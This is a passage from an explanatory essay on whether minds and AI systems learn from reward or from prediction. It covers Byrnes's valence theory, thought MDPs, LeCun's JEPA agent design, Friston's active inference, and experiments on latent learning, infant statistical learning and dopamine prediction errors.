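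A brain may also need different reward signals for different parts. Byrnes gives the example of a young songbird. The part that controls its singing should get more reward the better the song sounds. But the part that decides how to spend the day should find practice more rewarding when the song sounds worse, because a poor singer has more to learn.

Marblestone adds that dopamine neurons in songbirds respond to how closely each note matches the bird's memory of its tutor's song. When the bird sings to a mate instead of practising, the same circuits suppress these error signals. This supports the idea that a brain can compute rewards from its own memories, without food or pain, but it doesn't show that valence decides how long a thought lasts. Marblestone finds Byrnes's theory promising but says it is "far from validated in its details".

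### A common scale for choices

The philosopher Peter Carruthers reaches a related view through research on emotion. In *On Valence* (2023), he describes valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions. Someone choosing between a swim and a nap imagines each, feels good or bad about it, and generally picks the one that feels better. Without a common scale, it would be hard to compare the cold of the water with the pleasure of lying down.

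Carruthers also thinks that valence affects learning through the reward prediction error, and that it affects attention. He describes a bored proofreader who reads the word "island" and suddenly thinks of tropical fish. The word had unconsciously stirred memories of a Caribbean holiday, and their positive valence drew the proofreader's attention to them. This fits Byrnes's claim that valence helps determine what people think about.

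The two men don't mean quite the same thing by valence. Carruthers means the pleasant or unpleasant part of a feeling, which Byrnes treats as a separate signal. Carruthers also argues that valence represents how good or bad something is, and rejects a rival theory that it is an instruction for more or less of an experience. He argues, among other things, that people stare at a gruesome accident because it is horrible, and that they would look away if negative valence meant "less of this".

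That example is a problem for any simple rule that negative thoughts disappear. Carruthers's account supports Byrnes on how people choose between options, but it suggests that bad things can hold attention as strongly as good ones.

### When a reward learner would think

Thinking takes time, brings no reward by itself and doesn't change the outside world, so it isn't obvious why a system that learns only from reward would do it. Hanna and Corrado (2025) study this question in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, using a formal model in which thoughts are actions. "Model-free" means that the agent doesn't use a world model to look ahead.

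An RL problem is usually described as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible situations S, the actions A, the probabilities p of reaching each situation after each action, the rewards r and the discount γ. A "thought MDP" adds thought states T, thought actions C, and a rule for how each thought action changes the thought state.

At every step the agent is in some situation s and some thought state τ, and it picks either an ordinary action from A or a thought action from C. An ordinary action can change s and earn a reward, but doesn't change τ. A thought action changes τ but not s, and earns 0 reward. Both take one step, so each thought adds a step of discounting to later rewards.

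Hanna and Corrado assume that each thought action has only one possible result, that the agent can always reach some positive reward, and that rewards are never negative. If rewards could be negative, an agent could put off a punishment by thinking forever.

They prove that a fully optimal agent never thinks. Suppose it has k thoughts before acting, and acting from the final thought state is worth v. With a discount factor of γ for each thought, the value at the start is γᵏv, which is 0.81v for two thoughts and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent would do better to act that way immediately, so it wasn't optimal. An optimal agent already has the best action for every situation, so it gains nothing from thinking.

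An agent that is still learning may have something to gain. Learning replaces an ordinary action with a thought action only if

γv(s, τ′) > r(s, a) + γE[v(s′, τ)] for every ordinary action a.

Here v is the value of continuing with the agent's present behaviour, τ′ is the thought state that the thought leads to, and E is the average over the situations s′ that might follow the action. In words, the agent's behaviour in the new thought state must be better by enough to make up for the lost step.

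Suppose the best ordinary action is worth 0.5 and a thought would lead to a state worth 0.7. With a discount of 0.9, the thought is worth 0.63, so the agent thinks. If a second thought would lead to a state worth 0.75, that thought is worth 0.675 after the discount. This is less than the 0.7 the agent can get by acting, so it acts.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent starts in a thought state in which it always walks left, but it can switch to another in which it walks right. After one round of learning, it switches and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer switches when it is near the goal, and after ten, it walks right from any position without thinking.

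The agent already had the better behaviour, and the thought only triggered it. Hanna and Corrado trained agents in a grid of 25 squares to see where such behaviour might come from. The agents first imitated a demonstrator that announced "A" before heading for the bottom right corner and "B" before heading for the top left, and switched between the two goals at random. They then received a reward of 1 for visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left, and 0 otherwise.

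Agents that could output "A" and "B" learned the task much faster than agents that had the same early training but couldn't output the letters. A trained agent output "A", went to the first corner, output "B" and went to the second. Agents without the early training never learned the task, whether or not they could use the letters, because they didn't come across the reward. Here the agents learned from reward when to think, but only after they had learned useful thoughts by imitation.

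Hanna and Corrado also asked 11 language models to add up five four-digit numbers. When the models had to answer immediately, none got more than about 7% right. When the prompt included a line of working, their scores ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. But that line gave the correct running totals, so only one addition remained. The experiment shows how valuable a good thought state can be, but it is weaker evidence about whether the models would reach one by themselves.

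In Byrnes's model, each thought gets a valence as it occurs. An agent in a thought MDP, by contrast, can pick its thoughts by habit, without a critic, because past rewards have already made the useful ones more likely. This theory therefore explains how reward could teach a system to think, but it doesn't show that thinking requires evaluating each thought as it occurs.

People never reach the stage at which they can stop thinking, because no brain could store the best action for every situation. Hanna and Corrado suggest that thinking may be most useful to agents with limited capacity. Their model also assumes that the world does not change while the agent thinks, which fits chess better than driving.

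### Worry

If people drop thoughts with negative valence, it is odd that they worry so much. Byrnes considers a parent whose child hasn't come home on time. The parent wonders whether the child is hurt, then whether they've been arrested, then whether they've been murdered. The coconut example implies that this search should need an attractive ending, but the parent doesn't want any of these things to be true.

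Byrnes accepts that worry is a counterexample to his account of brainstorming, and explains it with a second mechanism, involuntary attention. A bad itch makes it nearly impossible to think about anything else. A thought about the itch may have negative valence and disappear, but the next one will also be about the itch. Byrnes suggests that the bodily feeling of anxiety works the same way, producing more unpleasant thoughts as a worried parent drops the earlier ones.

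Involuntary attention is a plausible explanation for itches, which have an obvious physical source. But it makes the theory harder to test, because Byrnes can also use it to explain why a thought with negative valence persists. To test the theory, he would need some way to detect involuntary attention other than by noticing that the thought persisted.

One of Alexander's readers, who goes by Gabriel and says he trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, has a different explanation. He thinks the brain learns about anything with a large value, good or bad, and then acts to get the better outcome. That would explain why people remember terrible events so well. Byrnes told Alexander that a brain region involved in visual attention seems to get its own reward for noticing frightening or exciting things, such as a lion.

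In a thought MDP, a thought's value depends on how much it improves the agent's next actions, so a frightening thought could be worth having if it leads the parent to phone the child's friends. This explains useful worry better than a rule that favours attractive thoughts does, but it doesn't explain why the parent goes on worrying after making every possible call.

### Unwelcome truths

People also accept many things they would rather not believe. This is less of a problem for Byrnes, because in his model prediction forces those beliefs on them. Reward can still influence beliefs indirectly, by affecting what evidence people look for. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can't do so at will, but can search for news stories about violent socialists and read the first fifty. The world model then learns from this biased sample as it would from any other data.

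The theory therefore predicts the fault of motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach conclusions one likes. Alexander gives the example of people who suspect they are behind on their taxes and so avoid opening the program that would tell them. Checking is an action, and reward can discourage actions. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) also traces a form of motivated reasoning in language models to RL.

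A rival explanation is that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them persuade others. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* gives an example that fits this poorly. Someone playing a computer game at 10 p.m. decides that going to bed half an hour late isn't so bad, even though there is nobody to persuade. Alexander thinks both explanations can be right. The benefits of persuasion might explain why evolution kept self-deception, while misdirected reward explains how it works.

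Byrnes's version also predicts that the fault will be worst where false beliefs have few direct consequences for the believer. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they would soon get wet. Mistaken political beliefs rarely harm the believer directly, so people don't learn from experience to check them. Byrnes thinks people need a motive to be honest about unwelcome facts, and that they can gain one by becoming proud of checking, which gives the search for their own errors some positive valence.

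### Whether anyone can measure valence separately

Byrnes's theory could be circular in the same way as Skinner's. Byrnes says that "people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence" should sound almost like a tautology. If someone does something they dread, Byrnes concludes that another part of the thought, such as getting it over with, must have appealed to them more, so nothing anyone did could count against his claim.

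He replies that the factual claim is a different one, namely that valence is a real signal in neurons, that many brain systems contribute to it, and that it alone finally determines whether a thought is kept or dropped. This could be false. Several signals in different parts of the brain might determine which thoughts are kept, or thoughts might replace one another through association, without any evaluation.

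In his own examples, however, Byrnes infers a thought's valence from whether the person pursued it. He says he can tell that the idea of subtracting 3 had negative valence because the person didn't follow it up. Carruthers reports that researchers have located valence in the brain without relying on what people go on thinking. They find positive valence mainly in networks that link the ventral striatum to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just behind the eyes, and negative valence mostly in networks that include the amygdala. But Carruthers uses "valence" in a different sense from Byrnes, and these largely separate networks show at most what might feed into Byrnes's single signal.

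Byrnes also predicts that lowering the valence of every thought would produce something much like depression, and that raising it would produce something much like mania. The resemblance is suggestive, but it is a weak test of the theory because psychiatrists had described both conditions long before he proposed it. A harder test would be to record a candidate valence signal while someone works on a problem, use it to predict which ideas they will drop, and then alter the signal to see whether they keep different ones.

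## The view that prediction does most or all of the work

Byrnes thinks prediction forms people's beliefs while reward shapes what they want. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes a similar distinction but thinks nearly all learning comes from prediction. The neuroscientist Karl Friston leaves reward out entirely. In his theory, an agent acts to make its observations match what it expects.

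### How much a reward can teach

LeCun compares intelligence to a cake: self-supervised learning is the cake, learning from human labels is the icing and RL is the cherry. In a set of slides, *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, LeCun (2022) estimates that RL gives a learner "a few bits for some samples", human labels give 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting video gives millions. Burfoot (2011) had already contrasted raw data with supervision in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, under the headings "The Stream is Vast" and "Supervision is Scarce".

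LeCun often mentions teenagers, who learn to drive in about 20 hours. If an instructor gave the learner one of four marks every minute, each mark would carry at most 2 bits, and the 1,200 marks in 20 hours would carry at most 2,400. A crude dashboard camera with 64 × 64 grey pixels, each with 256 possible shades, would use 32,768 bits per picture. At ten pictures a second, it would record about 23.6 billion bits in 20 hours. Most of this would be repetition, because each picture looks much like the last. But if only a thousandth of it were new, the camera would still provide about 10,000 times as many bits as the instructor. Even if the instructor marked every picture on a scale of 256 steps, the camera would record 4,096 times as many bits.

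This explains well where a driver's knowledge of roads, weight and braking could come from, but it doesn't show that the driver could manage without the 2,400 bits. The camera records just as much when the car is heading for a tree, and a learner that only predicted the video would get better at predicting crashes.

Video is also harder to predict than text. A language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a ball might roll left or right and the model has to predict a single frame, its best guess is a blurry average of the two. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, point out that decisions rarely need a prediction as detailed as a full frame.

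LeCun's solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which is trained without any reward to predict a summary of the next picture instead of its pixels. A network called an encoder turns the present picture into a list of numbers. A second encoder does the same for the next picture, and a predictor learns to predict the second list from the first. The encoders can leave out whatever is unpredictable, such as the position of each leaf beside the road, an example from Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). If the encoders gave the same numbers for every picture, prediction would be perfect but useless, so training also pushes them to keep as much information about the pictures as possible.

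### An agent with a built-in cost

A JEPA by itself only predicts. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes how to build an agent around one. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, an actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module scores those states for discomfort. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total cost, carries out the first action and starts again. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a "configurator" sets up the other modules for the task.

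The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers build in and learning can't change. For a robot, it might be high near extreme heat or when the battery is nearly empty, and low when the robot is standing up. TC is the trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic costs. Like other critics, it learns from its errors, here by comparing its predictions for states in memory with the intrinsic costs that followed.

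Planning this way is slow, and the agent can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a faster mode, in which a learned policy chooses an action directly from the state. The policy learns by copying the plans that the slow mode found.

LeCun considers this closer to optimal control, the branch of engineering that steers a system to minimise a known cost, than to RL. An agent that knows how its cost is calculated can work out how to reduce it without acting. If the predicted cost of taking a bend at v km/h is (v − 40)²/100, then at 60 km/h the cost is 4 and rises by about 0.4 for each extra km/h, so the agent can calculate that it should slow down. In ordinary RL, the agent doesn't have the formula. It takes the bend at 60 km/h, receives a reward of −4, and has to try another speed to find out whether faster or slower is better.

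That is an advantage, but the intrinsic cost is still a reward with the sign reversed, as LeCun writes. In his slides, he also calls the trainable part "equivalent to a critic in RL". His design removes rewards that come from outside the agent and that it can discover only by acting. Silver and colleagues would see this as a small change, since they already treat an animal's body, including its hunger, as part of its environment. The design is also much like Byrnes's picture of the brain, in which a fixed part rates outcomes as good or bad and a critic learns to predict those ratings. LeCun expects such agents to have something equivalent to emotions.

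In a section headed "Reward is not enough", LeCun argues against Silver and colleagues that most of a system's parameters would learn from predicting the world, so reward would play "a relatively minor role". This is plausible as a claim about how much the system learns from each source, but as a claim about behaviour it conflicts with the rest of his paper, where he writes that the design of the intrinsic cost "determines the nature of the agent's behavior". Safety researchers who criticise the design concentrate on this module for the same reason. Two robots with identical world models would go to opposite ends of a kitchen if one had a cost for heat and the other had a cost for cold.

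### LeCun's company

Nobody has built the complete agent yet. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part, because it must break a complex task into subgoals and he doesn't specify how. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to pursue the programme. According to Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026), investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before their investment. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that it had no product or research results of its own at the time.

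AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company would start with fundamental research and couldn't release a product in three months, as an ordinary AI start-up might, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In September 2026 its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, still described the company as being in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

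The published results are promising but modest. In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who later joined him released VL-JEPA, a model for images and language. With 1.6 billion parameters, it performed about as well on image understanding as the best conventional models with 2 billion. LeMagIT didn't consider that a feat in itself, but VL-JEPA also needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's training target but also found current models brittle. An earlier JEPA model, V-JEPA 2, has guided a robot in moving unfamiliar objects.

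*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026. His evidence for this has weakened. In 2022 he wrote that they could reason only in very limited ways and that giving one a new goal as it ran was "essentially impossible". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes language models that now carry out many long, complicated tasks, and finds little hard evidence that making them bigger will stop working. Their success counts against LeCun's view that prediction has to begin with video and needs a different architecture, but not against his argument about bits, because language models are also first trained by prediction.

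### Acting to make predictions come true

LeCun keeps a small reward, but Friston's theory, active inference, tries to do without one. It starts from surprise, which for an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the agent's model assigns to o. Suppose a woman's model assigns a probability of 0.99 to feeling warm and 0.01 to feeling cold. Warmth has a surprise of about 0.01 and cold about 4.6. If she feels cold, she can reduce her surprise by putting on a coat or by changing her model so that she expects cold.

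An agent usually can't calculate surprise exactly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It minimises a related quantity, the free energy:

free energy = surprise + divergence.

The divergence measures how far the agent's beliefs about the causes are from the best beliefs given the evidence. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. Perception lowers free energy by improving the beliefs, and action lowers it by changing what the agent senses.

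For this to produce purposeful behaviour, some expectations have to stay fixed. If the woman's model adapted freely, she would get used to expecting cold. In the theory, each expectation has a precision, which is how much it weighs against the evidence of the senses. A very precise expectation of warmth acts as a goal because it hardly changes when she feels cold, so the only way left to remove the mismatch is to put on the coat.

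Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, tested the idea on the mountain car, a standard RL problem. A car in a valley has to park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to take it straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. An RL agent would normally learn this from rewards or penalties over many attempts.

Friston and colleagues instead chose a target distribution of positions and speeds, centred on the parking spot. They then searched for extra forces that would carry any car there, and put the agent in this altered valley with its controls switched off. Over 16 trials, each with a random push, the agent learned to predict how the car would move. The researchers then removed the extra forces, stopped the learning and switched the controls on. The agent still predicted that the car would be carried to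 the parking spot, so it used the engine to make that happen. It backed away, gained speed, climbed the hill and held its position at the top, even in simulated wind.

When the researchers slightly lowered the precision of the agent's expectations, the car rocked back and forth more than it needed to before climbing. At lower precision it moved about in the valley without clear direction, and at the lowest it no longer resisted gravity. Friston and colleagues compare this to the reduced movement in Parkinson's disease, in which people lack dopamine. They suggest that dopamine may signal precision, whereas the usual theory is that it signals reward prediction errors.

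The experiment shows that an agent can reach a goal without computing a reward or a value, but not that it can work out what to aim for, or even how to get there, without being told. The researchers picked the parking spot, and they had already found the trick of backing up when they searched for suitable forces, before they introduced the agent. They also gave the agent the right form of the equations of motion. They acknowledge that the target "encodes an implicit cost-function".

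The car was trained by something close to imitation. It learned to predict good trajectories while something else drove, and then followed the trajectories it predicted. A base language model similarly learns to predict human text, and then generates text from its predictions.

### The dark room

If agents only want to avoid surprise, they should go into a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and colleagues replied to this objection in 2009 that people do this when they go to bed, but can't stay there because they eventually get thirsty or hungry, and those states are surprising. This answer is incomplete, since an agent that fully expected to starve wouldn't be surprised when it did.

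*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives a better answer to the objection that an animal minimizing surprise would stay in a dark room. Surprise always depends on a model, and natural selection has given animals models in which hunger and thirst are unlikely. A long stay in a dark room would leave an animal hungry and thirsty, so it is very surprising under such a model, however little happens there. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a dark room might not surprise a bat. When the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith revived the objection, the review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* replied similarly that what counts as surprising differs between species and individuals.

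This meets the objection, but it stretches the word "expect". A prisoner in an unlit cell can be certain that tomorrow will be dark and still want to get out, yet in Friston's sense he expects light. Many later versions of active inference therefore separate the forecast of what each plan would lead to from a fixed distribution of preferred observations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* explains that without preferences, minimising free energy only fits the agent's beliefs to the world and doesn't lead the agent to pursue particular outcomes. The reply to the dark-room objection thus depends on adding information about which outcomes are good.

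### From preferences to rewards and back

Converting that information into a reward is easy. *Active inference* (2019) points out that one can read a reward function as the logarithm of a preference, or the other way round:

r(o) = ln P(o) + a constant,

where P(o) is the preferred probability of observation o. Someone who "expects" to be fed with probability 0.9 and hungry with probability 0.1 is like someone whose reward for being fed is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2.

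Researchers often make this conversion. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes active inference agents that reuse the reward functions of RL environments. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) concludes that choosing an agent's preferences amounts to designing a reward function, and cites a proof that one version of active inference maximises reward in problems of limited length. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021), Shin, Kim and Hwang treat expected free energy, which an agent minimises when it compares plans, as a negative value function.

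The match isn't perfect, because expected free energy usually includes a second term that favours plans that reduce the agent's uncertainty. This gives an active inference agent some reason to look at a map even if it will never make the trip, whereas an ordinary reward maximiser will look only if the map is likely to lead to more reward. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) presents this as a strength, because a single objective leads the agent both to explore and to pursue its preferences. But engineers can give an RL agent much the same tendency by adding a reward for finding things out.

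There is a similar conversion for behaviour. Suppose an agent has a default policy, which takes option i with probability qᵢ. The default might come from habit, or from a model that predicts what people do. Let rᵢ be the reward for option i, and look for new probabilities pᵢ that

maximise Σ pᵢrᵢ − b Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), with Σ pᵢ = 1.

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the divergence from the default, which is 0 if nothing changes and grows as the new policy moves away. The positive number b sets the price of moving away. Setting the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the total at 1, gives

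rᵢ − b ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − b − λ = 0.

Since b and λ are the same for every option, ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) equals rᵢ/b plus a constant. Therefore

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(rᵢ/b) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability is proportional to the default probability times exp(reward/b).

Suppose two options have default probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1, and b = 0.5. The first option keeps its weight of 0.9, because exp(0) = 1. The second gets 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. Always taking the second option would bring more reward, but the divergence penalty would be 1.15, so the score would be −0.15, compared with 0.25 for the mixture. The second option's probability would rise above 0.999 with b = 0.1, but only to 0.12 with b = 5.

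Prediction alone can produce the same 0.45. Suppose things always go well after the second option, but go well after the first only with probability exp(−2), or about 0.135. If someone knows the agent's defaults and learns that things went well, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it took the second option at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.135), or about 0.45. An agent that predicts "what I did, given that it went well" and then does it will behave exactly like the agent that maximised reward with a penalty. LeCun's slides use the same kind of exponential to turn energies into probabilities, so his costs can be converted too.

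An option with a default probability of 0 stays at 0, however large its reward. This is a precise version of Roitblat's complaint that reward can't create new actions, and it applies equally to an agent that works by prediction.

### Who says which outcomes are good

A set of rewards and a set of preferred observations can therefore describe the same behaviour, so it matters little which vocabulary a theorist uses. Active inference also has the problem Skinner had with the painting, so to test either theory, researchers must find out where the information about good outcomes came from before they look at what the agent does.

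In the mountain-car experiment, the researchers supplied the agent's preferences. Shin and colleagues infer them from what experts do. These agents receive no reward while they learn, but they depend on someone who already knows what good behaviour looks like. A base language model depends on human text in the same way.

Animals have to get some of their expectations from their genes. Friston's innate expectations therefore raise the same problem as Byrnes's innate rewards, because both have to apply to ideas that genes don't describe.

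Suppose an animal eats a kind of berry that none of its ancestors encountered, and feels full an hour later. Prediction can teach it that the berry leads to fullness, but not that fullness is good, so on all these theories something must already favour fullness. The theories differ on how the animal uses that information. It might need many rewarded meals to learn to pick the berries, or it might have learned enough about the world by watching to plan a trip to the bush after a single taste.

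## Whether animals and people learn without reward

If an animal can plan a trip to a berry bush after tasting the berries once, it must have learned where the bush was before it had any reason to care. Rats can do something similar. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of hungry rats in a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions. The first group found food at the end from the first day, the second never found any, and the third found food only from day 11. The third group soon ran the maze as well as the first, and even slightly better.

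Hugh Blodgett had reported a similar effect in 1929. Psychologists call it latent learning, because it doesn't show until the animal has a use for it. The food seems to have given the late group a reason to use what it already knew. If learning required food to strengthen each correct turn, the late group would have needed about as many days with food as the first group did.

But food isn't the only possible reward. The rats without food also improved somewhat over the days, so something was already favouring the right turns, perhaps the chance to leave the maze. Psychologists call the strengthening of behaviour through its consequences reinforcement. Jensen reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006) and found that some wrongly treated these experiments as unequivocal proof that learning doesn't need reinforcement.

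How much a rat learns without reward also depends on what it gets to do. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an old experiment in which some rats explored a maze for five days, with each trial ending at the empty spot where food would later be. Other rats only got used to being confined. The type of early exposure significantly affected how the rats later learned with food. So even if reward doesn't teach a rat the layout, it can affect what the rat learns by changing where it goes.

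Tolman went further and argued that rats have a "cognitive map", which lets them take shortcuts they have never tried. That claim has held up less well. Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, combined the results of attempts to repeat his best-known shortcut experiment and found that it replicated poorly, with little evidence that rats took shortcuts. Rats may therefore learn a maze without food but still not have a map in Tolman's sense.

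### Sounds that predict only each other

A procedure called sensory preconditioning avoids the problem of hidden rewards at the end of a maze. Wilfred Brogden described it in 1939, and Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, used a modern version with rats. It has three stages:

- The rats hear sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D. They get no food and have nothing to do.
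- The rats hear B followed by a food pellet, and D followed by nothing.
- The rats hear each sound without food, and the researchers measure how long they spend at the food port.

In the last stage, the six control rats spent longer at the port during A than during C, although neither sound had ever come before food. They must have learned that A leads to B in the first stage, when B had no value to them, and used that link later. If they had simply expected any sound to bring food, they would have spent as long at the port during C as during A.

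In eight other rats, the researchers silenced part of the orbitofrontal cortex before the final test. These rats still responded more to B than to D, but not more to A than to C. They could act on a sound that had come directly before food, but not on one linked to food only through another sound.

### Syllables and sentences

Babies face a similar problem when they hear speech, because speakers don't reliably pause between words. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether babies could find the words from statistics alone. They played 24 babies two minutes of a synthetic voice repeating four made-up words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order. The voice ran the words together without pauses or changes of stress. The only clue to where a word ended was the transitional probability, which for a syllable Y after a syllable X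 is

how often X is followed by Y / how often X occurs.

Within a word, the probability that one syllable would follow another was 1. For example, "da" always followed "bi". Between words it was about a third, because any of the three other words could come after "bidaku".

The researchers then repeated single items for as long as each baby kept looking at a blinking light. The babies listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the made-up words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in a new order. Another 24 babies had a harder test with "part-words", which joined the end of one word to the beginning of the next. They had heard the part-words during the two minutes, but less often than the words. They listened for 6.77 seconds to words and 7.60 seconds to part-words. The differences are small but statistically significant, and they suggest that the babies found the part-words less familiar.

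Nobody rewarded the babies for finding the words. Lights blinked while they listened, but the blinking was unrelated to the sounds, so it couldn't have taught them where a word ended, even if they enjoyed it. *Statistical learning* (Aslin, 2017) reports dozens of later confirmations, including some with other senses and other species. Babies can pick out "bidaku" as a unit this way, but they still have to learn what a word means and how to say it.

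In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon tested one version of Skinner's theory of language by checking whether parents approved of grammatical sentences more than ungrammatical ones. They concluded that there was not "even a shred of evidence" that parents did, as quoted in Seedhouse's history of the debate. Parents responded to what the child meant. They might say "yes" to "doggy runned away" if the dog had gone, and "no" to "it's Tuesday" on a Friday. Children learn grammar anyway, so explicit approval can't be what teaches it.

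This finding is narrower than its reputation suggests, because Brown and Hanlon counted only explicit approval and disapproval in the parent's next reply. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman, in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, studied 40 mothers and their children to see whether mothers were sensitive to ungrammatical sentences in other ways. For example, a mother might answer "yes, he ran away". Such a reply could help a child, but it shows the right form rather than rewarding the child, so it is closer to the demonstrations used in imitative learning.

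Being understood is a more plausible reward. A child who asks for juice often gets it, which is a good reason to talk. But "me want juice" usually works as well as "I want some juice", so this reward does little to teach the child grammar.

### Whether curiosity is the reward

All these learners may have been curious, and satisfying curiosity may be rewarding. Some evidence from the brain supports this. Kutlu et al. (2022) found that new, neutral stimuli triggered dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, a part of the striatum that researchers often link to reward. The release shrank as the mice got used to the stimuli. Artificially changing the dopamine response during this period also changed how well the mice later learned about the stimuli.

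Curiosity could explain why a baby keeps listening, but not how the baby learns that "da" follows "bi", because a reward doesn't identify the next syllable. Similarly, in the preconditioning experiment, A and C were equally new and each came before another new sound, so any reward for novelty should have been about the same for both pairs. The rats went to the food port when they heard A because they had learned which sound it predicted.

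Researchers can test whether a neutral sound is rewarding by seeing whether an animal will learn a new action to hear it. Costa and colleagues cite earlier evidence that animals don't do this for preconditioned sounds. They add that the dopamine response to A shrank as the rats learned that A predicted B, whereas it should have grown if B had been rewarding from the start.

A more direct test would pair one neutral sound with a noise that rats mildly like, and another with a noise they mildly dislike. The noises would have to be equally loud and equally new to the rats. If learning depends on how pleasant the noise is, the rats should learn the two pairs differently, but if they learn by prediction, they should learn both about equally well.

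### What dopamine neurons signal

The strongest evidence that brains also learn from reward comes from dopamine neurons. The human brain has only about 400,000 of them, mostly in two small areas of the midbrain (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020, *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*). In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the activity of many of these neurons in monkeys closely matched the reward prediction error used in reinforcement learning.

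Dopamine neurons fired more when a monkey got juice it didn't expect. After the monkey learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come after the light, they fired less than usual. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) report that 55 to 80% of recorded neurons behaved this way, and call the basic finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience.

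Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, reports that the signal starts within a tenth of a second of an unexpected reward and lasts less than a fifth of a second. Dopamine neurons normally fire three to five times a second and can briefly triple that rate. Their rate can't fall as far as it can rise, but almost all of them pause together when a reward is worse than expected, so the drop is easy to detect.

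Researchers have also shown that this signal can cause learning, using an effect called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts a food pellet, and then the light and a tone come together before the same pellet. The rat learns little about the tone. If the pellet is worth 1 and the light already predicts all of it, then

error = 1 − (1 + 0) = 0,

where the 0 in brackets is the value of the tone. There is nothing left for the tone to explain.

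*The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons when the pellet arrived. The rats then did learn to respond to the tone, as if the pellet had been better than expected. In another experiment, researchers briefly silenced the neurons when an expected reward arrived, and the rats later responded less to the cues that predicted it. Similarly, Diederen and Fletcher report that people who took L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, won more money in a learning task than people who took a drug that blocks dopamine.

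However, blocking can also fail in a way that a theory based only on value doesn't explain. Dudhabhate and Costa note that changing a reward's sensory properties can restore learning about the added cue. If a chocolate pellet replaces a banana pellet that the rat likes equally well, the error in value is still 0, so the rat must have noticed that the food wasn't the kind it expected.

### Dopamine errors without a reward

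Costa and colleagues recorded dopamine during the first stage of their preconditioning experiment, before any of the sounds were paired with food. All four sounds triggered dopamine release at first, and the responses shrank as the sounds became familiar. But the responses to B and D, which the rats could predict from A and C, shrank faster and further. If dopamine had responded only to novelty, all four responses should have shrunk equally.

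They checked this with two more groups of rats. After training five rats on A followed by B, they reversed the order, so that B came without warning. The dopamine response to B returned immediately, although B was familiar by then. With six other rats, they swapped the second sounds, so that A came before D and C came before B. The responses to B and D increased again, which suggests that the rats had been expecting a particular sound, not just any second sound.

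These errors occurred in the same brain regions that showed ordinary reward prediction errors when the food arrived. Recordings alone can't show that the dopamine caused the rats to learn, but earlier experiments had found that stimulating dopamine neurons could help learning in a similar task and that silencing them could prevent it. One result from the final test fits less well, because the control rats responded more to A than to C, but their dopamine responses to the two sounds were about the same. Costa and colleagues suggest that their recordings may have missed a difference in timing or in other parts of the striatum.

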